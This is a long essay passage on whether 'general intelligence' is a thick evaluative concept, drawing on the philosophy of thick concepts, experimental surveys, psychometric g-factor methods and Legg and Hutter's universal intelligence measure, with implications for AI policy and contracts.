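# Is general intelligence a thick evaluative concept, and what follows for AI policy?

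## Thick concepts and how to tell one

A thick concept both describes a thing and evaluates it. Courage and cruelty are the usual examples. Someone who calls a firefighter courageous reports that she accepted danger for the sake of something, and gives her credit for it. Someone who calls a prank cruel reports that it made a person suffer, and condemns it. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little or no description. Someone told only that Tom did something wrong learns almost nothing about what he did. Purely descriptive concepts, such as square or wooden, carry no evaluation.

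Philosophers have discussed thick concepts since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in ethics. The topic now matters in practice because contracts, laws and company announcements about artificial intelligence rely on terms such as "general intelligence", "understanding" and "agent". If these seemingly descriptive terms are thick, some disputes about them concern what deserves the name, and testing alone will not settle those disputes. *Making Intelligence* (2022) classes intelligence as thick, a term of praise that also describes abilities, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as a "thick evaluation" of how a system behaves in context. The rival view is that "intelligent" works like "athletic". Many people admire athletes, so calling someone athletic is usually a compliment, but praise is not part of the word's meaning.

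The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, Williams held that the world guides the use of these concepts and that they in turn guide action. The world guides the use of "cruel" in that a speaker cannot correctly apply it to just any act she dislikes. "Cruel" guides action in that, where it applies, it "often provides someone with a reason for action", in this case a reason to stop. Williams held that thin concepts only guide action. This contrast is disputable, since a moral realist, who believes that there are facts about what is good, will say that the world guides the use of "good" as well. Philosophers have found it hard to define thickness in a way that suits every side.

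Thick concepts need not be moral, so intelligence could be one without being a moral concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists "wise" and "dogmatic" as examples that concern knowledge and belief.

### Three accounts of the evaluation

Everyone in the debate agrees that people usually condemn what they call cruel. They disagree about where the condemnation comes from.

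R. M. Hare, and later Simon Blackburn, took description and evaluation to be separable parts of a thick concept. On the simplest version, "rude" picks out acts that cause offence by showing disrespect, and a speaker who uses it adds disapproval. One advantage of this view is that a handful of thin concepts plus ordinary description would account for hundreds of thick words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn also argued that criticism depends on the separation. Some men call adult women "cute" and admire them for looking childlike and unthreatening. To say what is wrong with this, a critic has to be able to separate the look from the admiration.

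John McDowell's 1981 argument is the best-known attack on the simple version. Imagine a community with its own concept of some virtue, and an outsider who neither shares the community's outlook nor can imagine sharing it. If the concept were a description with an attitude attached, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude, and still predict which new cases the insiders would include. McDowell thought this impossible. On his view, someone with no feel for the sexual morality behind "lewd" would not know whether the word applied to a new case. Many philosophers, Williams among them, concluded that a thick concept fuses description and evaluation. Their view gets some support from the fact that people struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using the word "cruel".

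Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) replied with a more careful separable account. On their analysis, to call an act courageous is roughly to say that the act is good, that the agent accepts harm or a risk of harm in pursuit of goods that outweigh the harm, and that acts with this feature are good because of it. Because the description itself includes the word "goods", an outsider who does not know which goals the community counts as good cannot tell courage from recklessness, just as McDowell said. Yet the analysis uses only ordinary description and the thin concept good.

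This reply seems to have limited success. The outsider's failure no longer proves that the concept is a fusion, but Elstein and Hurka have given up a value-free description that covers exactly the right cases, which is the part that interests anyone who drafts contracts. A checklist without value judgements will not pick out the courageous acts, whether the concept has two parts or one.

McDowell and others who think a thick concept has no parts still have to explain how it can be evaluative in the way "good" is and descriptive in the way "wooden" is. Jonathan Dancy suggests that a competent user must grasp the kinds of practical difference the concept can make, which is more than knowing when it applies. The argument about the outsider also has a gap. Chemists discovered through research that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of the word "water". Research might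 similarly uncover a value-free pattern behind "lewd", which an outsider could then use. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim that no such pattern exists.

On the pragmatic view, a thick word's meaning is descriptive, and the overall evaluation comes from how people usually use the word. Pekka Väyrynen (2013) gave the most developed version, and his best evidence comes from words whose values many people reject. People who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, but they also avoid saying that she *isn't* chaste or asking whether she is. This is surprising if the praise is part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, because neither the denial nor the question asserts that she is chaste. The praise seems to remain in all three cases, as background assumptions do. In another example, a speaker who enjoyed a carnival complains that it wasn't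 lewd and hopes it will be lewd next year. She seems to use "lewd" in its ordinary sense without disapproval.

Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is implied in the background of the conversation. Listeners assume it by default because they know that most people who use the word hold that attitude. On this account, "cruel" differs from "athletic" mainly in how regularly its users share an evaluation.

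Defenders of evaluative meaning point to flat denials. "Cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds close to a contradiction, whereas a person who says she has to work can naturally add that she may come to the party anyway. Brent Kyle also offers an explanation of the "chaste" evidence. If calling Isolde chaste means saying that her restraint is good, then people who see no good in it will think that nobody is chaste, and they will avoid questions that imply someone might be. Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, argue more generally against the view that speakers convey the evaluation without asserting it, though they think slurs may well work that way. Matti Eklund raises a possible problem for Väyrynen. If people can object to "good" itself, and "good" then behaves as "chaste" does, Väyrynen's argument would imply that even thin words are descriptive.

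### What speakers accept

Much of this evidence consists of philosophers reporting what sounds odd to them. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, instead surveyed native English speakers online. They recruited 868 people, excluded 89 who failed a training round, and analysed the answers of the remaining 779. Each participant read sentences in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back. In the thick-term conditions, the speaker called a person or a person's behaviour rude or friendly, then added "but by that I am not saying something negative" (or "positive", for friendly). Participants rated on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes) whether the speaker had contradicted herself.

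For comparison, other participants saw speakers take back either something a word strictly entails or a conversational implicature, which is a hint that listeners work out from what a speaker has said. Taking back the evaluation should sound as bad as denying that a couch is furniture if the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, and fine if it is only a hint.

| What the speaker took back | Example | Mean contradiction rating |
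|---|---|---|
| Entailed content | a couch, but not furniture | 7.33 |
| Evaluation, negative thick terms | rude, cruel | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| Evaluation, positive thick terms | friendly, honest | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
| A hint common to most contexts | ate "some" cookies, possibly all | 3.04 |
| A hint tied to one context | good-value chocolate, no advice to buy it | 2.70 |

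Thick terms as a group scored much closer to entailment than to hints, though the differences from both were statistically significant. Willemsen and Reuter read this as favouring evaluative meaning, which fits the results for negative words closely but those for positive words less clearly. Calling behaviour "honest" while denying any praise scored 5.12, just above the middle of the scale. The equivalent scores were 5.38 for "courageous" and 8.05 for "cruel". Since "intelligent" is a positive word, it would be a mistake to apply the figure for "cruel" to it.

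The experiment tested only the version of the pragmatic view on which the evaluation is a conversational implicature. On other versions it may be, for instance, a background assumption, which can be much harder to take back. The twelve thick terms tested were all ethical, and "intelligent" was not among them. The experimenters also deliberately excluded words with contested values, such as those about religion and sexual morality. That is sensible design, but it removes "chaste" and "lewd", the words Väyrynen's case relies on most.

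Later findings on the gap between positive and negative words are mixed. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (2022) reported the same gap for "good" and "bad". This is a problem for the method, because if any word has evaluation in its meaning, "good" does, and a sentence that disowns its praise ought to sound as contradictory as any. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation Social Expectations and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, proposed that positive words have a second, weaker use, in which a speaker can convincingly claim to be neutral. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, or between moral, epistemic and aesthetic ones.

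The 2026 result bears more directly on the idea that words like "intelligent" carry praise only by association. An earlier conference paper, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), had found that a word's emotional tone and the words it appears with in large bodies of text predict how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation, which suggests learned association. But when *Thickness is more than affective valence* compared thick terms with descriptive words of equally pleasant or unpleasant tone, the thick terms still behaved differently, so pleasantness cannot be the whole explanation. Its stock examples of thick terms include "smart", and the abstract of a 2024 talk by Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani on the same three languages, posted on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, lists "clever". These classifications are starting points for the research, not findings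 about those two words.

Another method relies on word counts rather than people's judgments about contradictions. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, counted how often "truly" and "really" come before each of 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English. They reasoned that these words tend to intensify an evaluation, so "truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" does not. On a scale where the average adjective scores 1, "honest" scored 1.14 and "sunny" 0.20, although a standard dictionary of emotional tone rates the two words as equally positive. So some words have a positive tone without expressing an evaluation, and the pragmatic reading of "intelligent" would be easier to defend if "intelligent" turned out to be one of them.

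The list did not include "intelligent". The nearest words were "stupid", at 1.63, and "wise", at 0.89, both in the range where an adjective is probably evaluative. With two outliers set aside, the scores sorted 39 of 43 adjectives correctly into evaluative and non-evaluative. But "loud" scored 1.02, above "wise", and "cruel" scored only 0.56, so a single word's score is weak evidence. Someone could look up "intelligent" in the same collection in an afternoon, though the method covers only adjectives and could not test the noun phrase "general intelligence".

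Results about people may not carry over to machines. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, found in 18,301 sentences from Reddit that adjectives applied to living things are more likely to be evaluative than adjectives applied to objects. The signal is weak, since the best statistical model classified about 62% of cases correctly, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Still, "intelligent" may carry more praise when people say it of a colleague than of a thermostat.

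### Thick concepts in science

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that, for some subjects, it is neither possible nor desirable for scientists to measure the descriptive part of a concept and leave the evaluative part to others. Her main example is well-being. Psychologists study it under at least three conceptions: a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which covers things like competence, relationships and meaning. Choosing among them means taking a position on what it is for a life to go well. The choice also limits what a study can find. For example, a researcher who measures only feelings could not find that a tortured artist's life is going well.

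In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic, or prudential value judgement (a prudential judgement is about what is good for a person). "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. If general intelligence is thick, "larger models are more generally intelligent" is plausibly another. Alexandrova keeps this idea separate from the debates over thick concepts, so a scientist can use it without choosing between McDowell and Väyrynen.

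Alexandrova argues that scientists can't avoid value judgements by making their claims conditional. She finds the basis for the conditional approach in Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), which distinguishes appraising a thing against an ideal one endorses from estimating how far it has the features that some ideal specifies. A scientist could then say "*if* well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes go with less of it" without endorsing any view of well-being. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose what goes after the "if". Scientists could use whatever the community means by well-being, but communities disagree within themselves. They could run the study on every conception, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God, and making a shortlist means judging which are plausible. They could also leave the choice to philosophers or voters,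 but she objects that value judgements recur throughout the work, down to details of protocol, and that scientists learn about value from the facts they find. Developmental psychologists, for example, hold that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what institutions do to orphans.

That last argument is her strongest, and also the one least certain to apply to AI. It depends on long experience of watching people do well and badly. A lab that chooses the tests for its own product may have acquired less wisdom from such experience, and it has more to gain from the answer.

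Alexandrova thinks the role of values in science needs limits, and she names two dangers. Imposition happens when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Inattention happens when scientists do not notice that they have made a value judgement, like the UK Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" She treats objectivity as a property of the process. Values may enter if they have come through public scrutiny that gives a community reason to trust them and that no person or group can hijack. She offers three rules: bring the value presuppositions in methods and measures into the open, check whether they hold steady across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. Once everyone has fixed the definitions, methods and standards of evidence, values should play no further part in whether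 a hypothesis passes. A company may therefore define general intelligence by its own standards, say so, and report honest results, but it may not change the definition after seeing the scores.

### Three tests for a suspect term

This report draws on the debate for three provisional tests to apply to "general intelligence" and related concepts. Philosophers have no agreed set of tests for identifying thick concepts.

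The cancellation test checks whether a speaker can apply the term and disown the evaluation without sounding contradictory or odd. If the evaluation is part of the term's meaning, whether separable from the description or fused with it, disowning it should sound wrong. On the pragmatic view, a flat denial may still sound odd out of habit, but a softer form such as "whether or not that is a good thing" should sound fine. The trouble with "good" and "bad" shows that the test isn't conclusive, because ratings of contradiction seem to reflect politeness and weakened uses of a word as well as its meaning.

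It is also easy to cancel the wrong evaluation. Someone who says that a system is highly intelligent, but that she wishes nobody had built it, denies that the system is good overall, but not that it is good in some respect, such as at thinking. A thick term would carry that narrower kind of praise. Similarly, a bank robber can be courageous without being good overall. So the fact that many people find advanced AI both intelligent and frightening is not evidence for the pragmatic view.

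McDowell's extension test checks whether someone who does not grasp the evaluation could tell which new cases the term covers. McDowell's followers predict that this outsider would fail, and so do Elstein and Hurka, so a failure cannot decide between them. The simple separable account and the plain pragmatic view predict success. However, the pragmatic view can allow a smaller evaluation inside the description, like the "goods" inside courage, and an outsider who did not grasp that evaluation would fail too. Outsiders can also fail because the term is vague or its definition is badly written, and they can succeed by finding a proxy that happens to match so far.

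In the agreed-facts test, we check whether people who accept all the same measurements still disagree about whether the term applies, and why. Philippa Foot claimed in her 1958 work on "rude" that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must, to be consistent, accept that it is rude. If she was right, agreement on the facts should settle the evaluation too. But Alexandrova's psychologists could agree on every questionnaire result and stress hormone level and still disagree about whose life is going well. If evaluation helps fix which cases a term covers, the remaining disagreement should follow what people value. On the pragmatic view, it should come from vagueness or different definitions, and a stipulation should end it. For example, two people can agree on how many hairs a man has and still disagree about whether he is bald, even if no values are at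 stake. The test therefore depends mostly on why people disagree, which is the hardest part to establish because people don't always disclose their motives for preferring a definition.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose that speakers can easily call a system generally intelligent while denying that they are praising it, but people who see the same test scores disagree about whether it qualifies, depending on which abilities they think matter. The pragmatic view would explain why speakers can easily deny the praise, and a small evaluative element in the description would explain why people disagree about the scores. Two companies could then sign a contract that depends on the term, believing that they had agreed on something measurable, and discover their disagreement only when the scores came in.

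## Intelligence tests and the case for calling intelligence evaluative

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and titled its last section "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He argued that whether we judge something to be behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. This differs from the view that intelligence is thick, although the section's title looks like an early statement of that view. If we can explain and predict what something does, Turing wrote, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One observer may see intelligence where another, who has worked out the rules the thing follows, sees none. Turing had tried a rough experiment along these lines with chess. A judge plays against a person and also against a "paper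 machine", meaning someone who follows written rules by hand, and may find it hard to tell which is which.

None of this concerns praise. Scholars disagree about how strong a claim Turing meant to make. Peter Millican reads him as warning against prejudice in judgments about machines. Others think he made the observer's response part of the concept. Colour may work this way, with a thing counting as red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Even if they are right, a concept can depend on an observer without being evaluative, since calling a brick red doesn't praise it. Turing's two observers also disagree because one knows more than the other, so their case would not count under the agreed-facts test. Intelligence tests give a better reason to call intelligence evaluative.

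### How psychologists extract g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, which looks for the same pattern in birds, summarises the human findings. Full IQ tests typically include 11 to 17 measures of abilities such as memory, basic maths and spatial reasoning. Scores on these measures correlate positively, and a single factor accounts for about half of the variation. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first extracted this factor, called it g, for "general".

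To find g, a psychologist gives several tests to many people and calculates the correlation between the scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that a score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other. An invented example uses four tests, including digit span, in which people repeat a string of numbers from memory.

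| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Visual puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The psychologist then asks whether one hidden score could produce all these correlations. A test's correlation with the hidden score is called its loading. If the tests have nothing in common except this score, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The psychologist can then find the square of vocabulary's loading by multiplying its correlations with arithmetic and visual puzzles and dividing by the correlation between those two: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for visual puzzles and 0.5 for digit span.

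Squaring a test's loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, and here the shares average about 44%. Real tables never fit this neatly, so software looks for the loadings that fit most closely. A person's g score is a weighted sum of her test scores, with more weight given to tests with higher loadings.

The calculation involves no value judgements, but someone has to choose the tests. Suppose the psychologist drops the visual puzzles and digit span and adds two more language tests, and that the three language tests correlate at 0.80 with one another and at 0.56 with arithmetic. The loading for vocabulary rises to 0.89, that for arithmetic falls to 0.63, and the factor now accounts for 70% of the variation. People who are good with words move up the ranking, although nobody's abilities have changed.

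Psychologists have a good answer to this. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, a brain-imaging study, compared four groups of people who had taken different sets of tests. It relied on earlier findings that g factors from different sets are statistically equivalent, provided that the tests "measure intelligence broadly enough". My invented set of language tests would fail that condition. But someone still has to decide what counts as broad enough, and sets of tests can produce equivalent g factors even if they all leave out the same ability.

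The materials used in a test can also affect the results. *Education without intelligence* (Gatley 2025) describes a 1979 study by Robert Serpell of children in England and Zambia. English children did better with pen and paper, Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to working with, and the groups did equally well with clay.

The choice of people matters because g summarises differences between them. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* (2026) derived a g factor from 31,897 participants in the UK Biobank health study, a large sample that does not represent humanity because its members were 46 to 83 years old and 91% British. The date of testing can matter too. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018 and found that scores rose while the correlations used to derive g weakened. *Beyond Structure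 and Change* (2026) found that g is robust across people but does not by itself organise change within one person as they develop.

Then someone has to choose what would show that the factor is worth having. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor it found in dogs as "only a statistical construct" until other evidence validates it, and checks it against the dogs' tendency to explore and their interest in new things. For people, the usual checks are health, school results and success at work. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first IQ test in 1905 to find pupils with learning difficulties, so school was the relevant outcome from the start. The psychologist Arthur Jensen's standard for a valid test plainly relies on a value judgement about which activities are important. According to *Making Intelligence*, he held that tests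 are valid if they improve predictions of how people perform in a "larger, more important sphere of activity".

### The argument that measurement embeds values

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li build on choices like these in *Making Intelligence*. They argue that because intelligence is a thick concept, which abilities count depends partly on values, and that which outcomes validate a test also depends on values. They conclude that nobody can measure intelligence without relying on ethical values, and they extend the argument to the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI systems.

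Their main philosophical source is a 2002 paper by Elizabeth Anderson. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, quote her definition of a thick concept, which has three conditions. Facts guide the concept's use, it licenses conclusions about what is good or what people should do, and "interests and values guide the extension of the concept". The third condition, which matters most here, means that the things a thick concept covers belong together because of how they bear on something people care about.

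People use "intelligent" as a term of praise. Gatley points out that teachers praise pupils as "bright" or "intelligent" but have learned not to call them "stupid", and argues that schools should drop both kinds of label. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) gives the history. Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", thought that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior. The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, though he later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

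This history shows that people have treated intelligence as a measure of human worth and that this did great harm, but it can't establish that worth is part of the word's meaning. Cave also describes how nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls to rank races, yet "skull size" is a purely descriptive term. Cave expressly takes no position on the science of general intelligence.

**Do values decide which abilities count?** Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that ideas of intelligence vary between and within cultures, and that experts disagree about which abilities to include. They attribute this disagreement to values. It could also come from vagueness, or from psychologists' different theories of how the mind works.

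*The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (Lippmann, 1922) asks readers to imagine four sports experts who must devise a test of athletic ability. The test can take no more than an hour and must measure the athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. The experts would have to decide how much weight to give sprinting relative to endurance or aim, and they would probably favour their own sports. Yet "athletic" is the stock example of a descriptive word, so the need to choose tasks doesn't show that a concept is thick. A week earlier, in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Lippmann had contrasted intelligence tests with foot rules and scales, which measure qualities that people have learned to isolate. This is a serious complaint about the tests, but it doesn't depend on anyone admiring intelligence.

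Values guide the choice of outcome used to validate an intelligence test. A psychologist who checks scores against exam results rather than, say, kindness to neighbours has a view about what the test is for. But whether the scores predict exam results is a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that values should also affect how much evidence researchers demand when mistakes would have serious consequences. That seems right, but it applies equally to tests of other things, such as lead in drinking water.

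They also warn that test scores can be self-fulfilling. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils may well score higher next time, and the test will seem to have explained their success. This is a good reason to be careful with tests, but it doesn't by itself show that intelligence is evaluative, because a coach who trained only the boys who ran fastest at ten would create the same loop.

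Measuring intelligence embeds ethical values in the sense that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li intend. But they use "ethical values" broadly, for any consideration about which actions are worth pursuing or which outcomes are worth bringing about. On that definition, a chemist who studies battery materials because the world needs better batteries also relies on ethical values. The breadth of the definition doesn't undermine their practical advice that people who design tests should state and defend their choices. However, the claim that intelligence is special because it is thick needs separate support.

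Risjord and colleagues accept that thick concepts belong in science but deny that the values in those concepts must affect the results. Their example is hypersegregation, a term that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced to describe and condemn a pattern of housing in American cities. A group is hypersegregated in a city if it scores at least 0.6 on four or more of five measures of segregation. Massey and Denton relied on values when they decided which patterns to include. But when Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to 2000 census data, they found black–white hypersegregation in 29 metropolitan areas. Anyone who did the same calculations would get 29, whatever they thought of segregation.

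This is a good reply to the claim that thickness makes measurement hopeless, but it works less well for intelligence than for housing. Massey and Denton could define an uneven spread of residents and then look for the best index of it. A psychologist who has no definition of intelligence apart from the test chooses the definition by choosing the test, along with any values that are part of that definition.

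### The case for a descriptive reading

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring openly adopted such a definition. "Intelligence is what the tests test", he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) lists the line among complaints that intelligence testing is circular, because psychologists can only check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. But Boring offered it as a deliberately narrow starting point, which psychologists could widen as they found out what else the scores correlated with. He wished they had picked a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

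Boring's example of the trouble this causes supports the pragmatic view. Army psychologists had reported that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public took this as an insult, "We are a nation of fourteen-year-olds!" Boring replied that the figure meant only that this one capacity stops growing at about fourteen, just as in height Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds. On his account, people had read a judgement into a purely descriptive number. He also mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low, and said that nobody questioned their value. But later in the same article Boring departed from his neutral definition when he discussed what it would mean if "bright parents have a stupid son".

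Psychologists can treat g in the same modest way, as only a summary of how test scores correlate. This also avoids a technical objection. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that factor analysis shows that one hidden cause could produce the correlations, but doesn't rule out other causes. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* describes one alternative, in which abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary helps with abstract puzzles and vice versa, so the scores become correlated even though no general ability causes them to. Psychologists who use g only as a summary don't need to decide between these explanations, but they can't say that people do well *because* they have more g, as many users of the tests want to.

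The everyday word may also have a descriptive definition. The philosopher Michael Hand, whose view Gatley discusses, holds that intelligence is an aptitude for "theory-intensive activities". He lists proofs and explanations among the products of these activities, but also plots and excuses, so a gifted liar counts as intelligent. This fits ordinary speech, in which a soldier can call an enemy general she hates intelligent to warn her own side, without complimenting him.

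The soldier's remark does, however, credit the general with being good at working out what to do. The philosopher Peter Geach's 1956 argument that "good" works like "big" helps explain what kind of evaluation this is. A red car is a car and is red, but a big flea is only big for a flea. In the same way, a good burglar is good as a burglar, and saying so doesn't imply approval of burglary. Geach thought that moral uses of "good" follow the same pattern, so the grammar alone doesn't separate ethics from everything else. The difference lies in the standard being applied, since we can measure someone against the standards of burglary without thinking that anyone ought to meet them.

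The word "sharp" describes an edge. Because knives are for cutting, a sharp knife is to that extent a good one, but sharpness doesn't make a stone on a beach any better. "Intelligent" may work in much the same way, as a word for whatever makes someone good at thinking. Calling someone intelligent would then evaluate her performance without implying that she is admirable or that the world is better for having more people like her.

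Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li do not make this distinction. When they extend their argument to AI, they count approval, praise and success all as evaluation, and their evidence is that a system with a higher benchmark score is more successful. I think the argument claims too much here, because success at a task is a matter of performance, and getting from performance to ethics takes a further step.

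### What the three tests favour

The first test is cancellation, or whether a speaker can deny the evaluation without contradiction. "She is highly intelligent, and whether that's a good thing is another matter" sounds fine, while "She is highly intelligent, but no good at learning, reasoning or solving problems" sounds close to a contradiction. So "intelligent" seems to commit a speaker to a judgement about performance, but not to ethical approval. This conclusion rests on intuition, and a survey might not settle it, because people often accept denials of praise even for "honest". The test also can't distinguish evaluating performance from describing it, because "athletic, but no good at any physical activity" sounds just as odd. Cancellation is easy with g, since a psychologist can report someone's g score and add that she attaches no value to it without seeming to misunderstand the statistics.

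For the extension test, imagine a monk who cares only for piety and cannot see why anyone would prize cleverness. He could probably still tell which novices were clever. He would have to understand standards of performance, such as what counts as a right answer or a quicker route, but he would not have to admire the people who meet them. He could do even better with g. Once someone had given him a starting set of tests, he could calculate how strongly any new task correlates with the others without asking what the tasks were for.

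The best evidence that intelligence is an evaluative concept comes from the agreed-facts test. Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. Beth Visser and colleagues found that most of the seven correlate closely with general intelligence, and argued that musical and bodily ability are better described as talents. Two people could accept all these correlations and still disagree about whether a fine dancer's skill counts as intelligence. One of Gardner's objections to the standard definition was that it leads to "disdain for those who happen not to be psychometrically bright". He was using a view about who deserves respect to argue for what the word should cover.

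The pragmatic view can explain this too. If a descriptive word brings prestige, people will try to apply it more widely. Chess players have campaigned for governments to recognise chess as a sport, partly because recognition can bring funding, but nobody concludes that "sport" is an ethical term. Gardner's case shows that values affect where people *want* the boundary to go, which is weaker than what Anderson's third condition requires.

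Together, the tests favour a descriptive reading of g and a performance reading of "intelligent". They provide little evidence that ethical praise is part of the meaning of either term. Ethical judgements enter mainly when someone decides which performances matter and what should happen to people who score badly.

The word "general" makes those decisions harder to avoid. A knife is for cutting, so we know what its sharpness is good for. Hardly anyone could say what a general thinker is for, so somebody has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much each one counts. Two people who fully agree on what counts as doing well at chess, nursing and tax law can still disagree about which of the three a generally intelligent system must be able to do.

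## Definitions of general intelligence that aim to be neutral

Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence by a fixed range of tasks, so that anyone could apply the definition, whatever they value. They can replace the loose everyday concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose, without having to discover what people already mean by "general intelligence". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this procedure explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

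One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which once covered almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the remaining animals have far more in common. Another was "warm", which physicists replaced with temperature. Someone just in from the snow may disagree with her husband about whether the bath is warm, but they can check with a thermometer whether it is at 38 degrees.

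Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful, as simple as possible, and similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses. By "fruitful" he meant that scientists could use it to state many general laws. He thought an explication could be better or worse, but not true or false. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone who replaces a puzzling concept with a tidy scientific one has changed the subject.

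A definition of general intelligence could leave out any praise, just as temperature leaves out the comfort that "warm" suggests. But Strawson's objection would still apply, because the definition's success would not show that the everyday concept was free of praise. Values could also return through Carnap's requirements of similarity and fruitfulness. Researchers judge similarity partly by whether a definition agrees with their sense of who is intelligent. Fruitfulness depends on what they want the concept for, since one that helps predict which jobs a machine can do may be useless for studying how it learns.

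### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and robots. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and took the common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

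| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: any rule that picks the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
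| Σ | The sum over all the environments, meaning every one that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment can be any game or task with a score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

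The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure how well people would score.

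The formula therefore contains a judgement about good reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports tying intelligence to good decisions. This dispute is about how to reason well, and taking part in it doesn't require an ethical position.

Legg and Hutter said that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They reasoned that computation, unlike IQ test puzzles, is not the product of any one culture. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. The measure therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes how many bits each description takes, and a different machine can produce a different ranking of agents.

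Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent 2 scores 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, A takes 1 bit to describe and B takes 3, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. On another machine, A takes 3 bits and B takes 1.

| | A = 1 bit, B = 3 bits | A = 3 bits, B = 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.475 | 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2125 |
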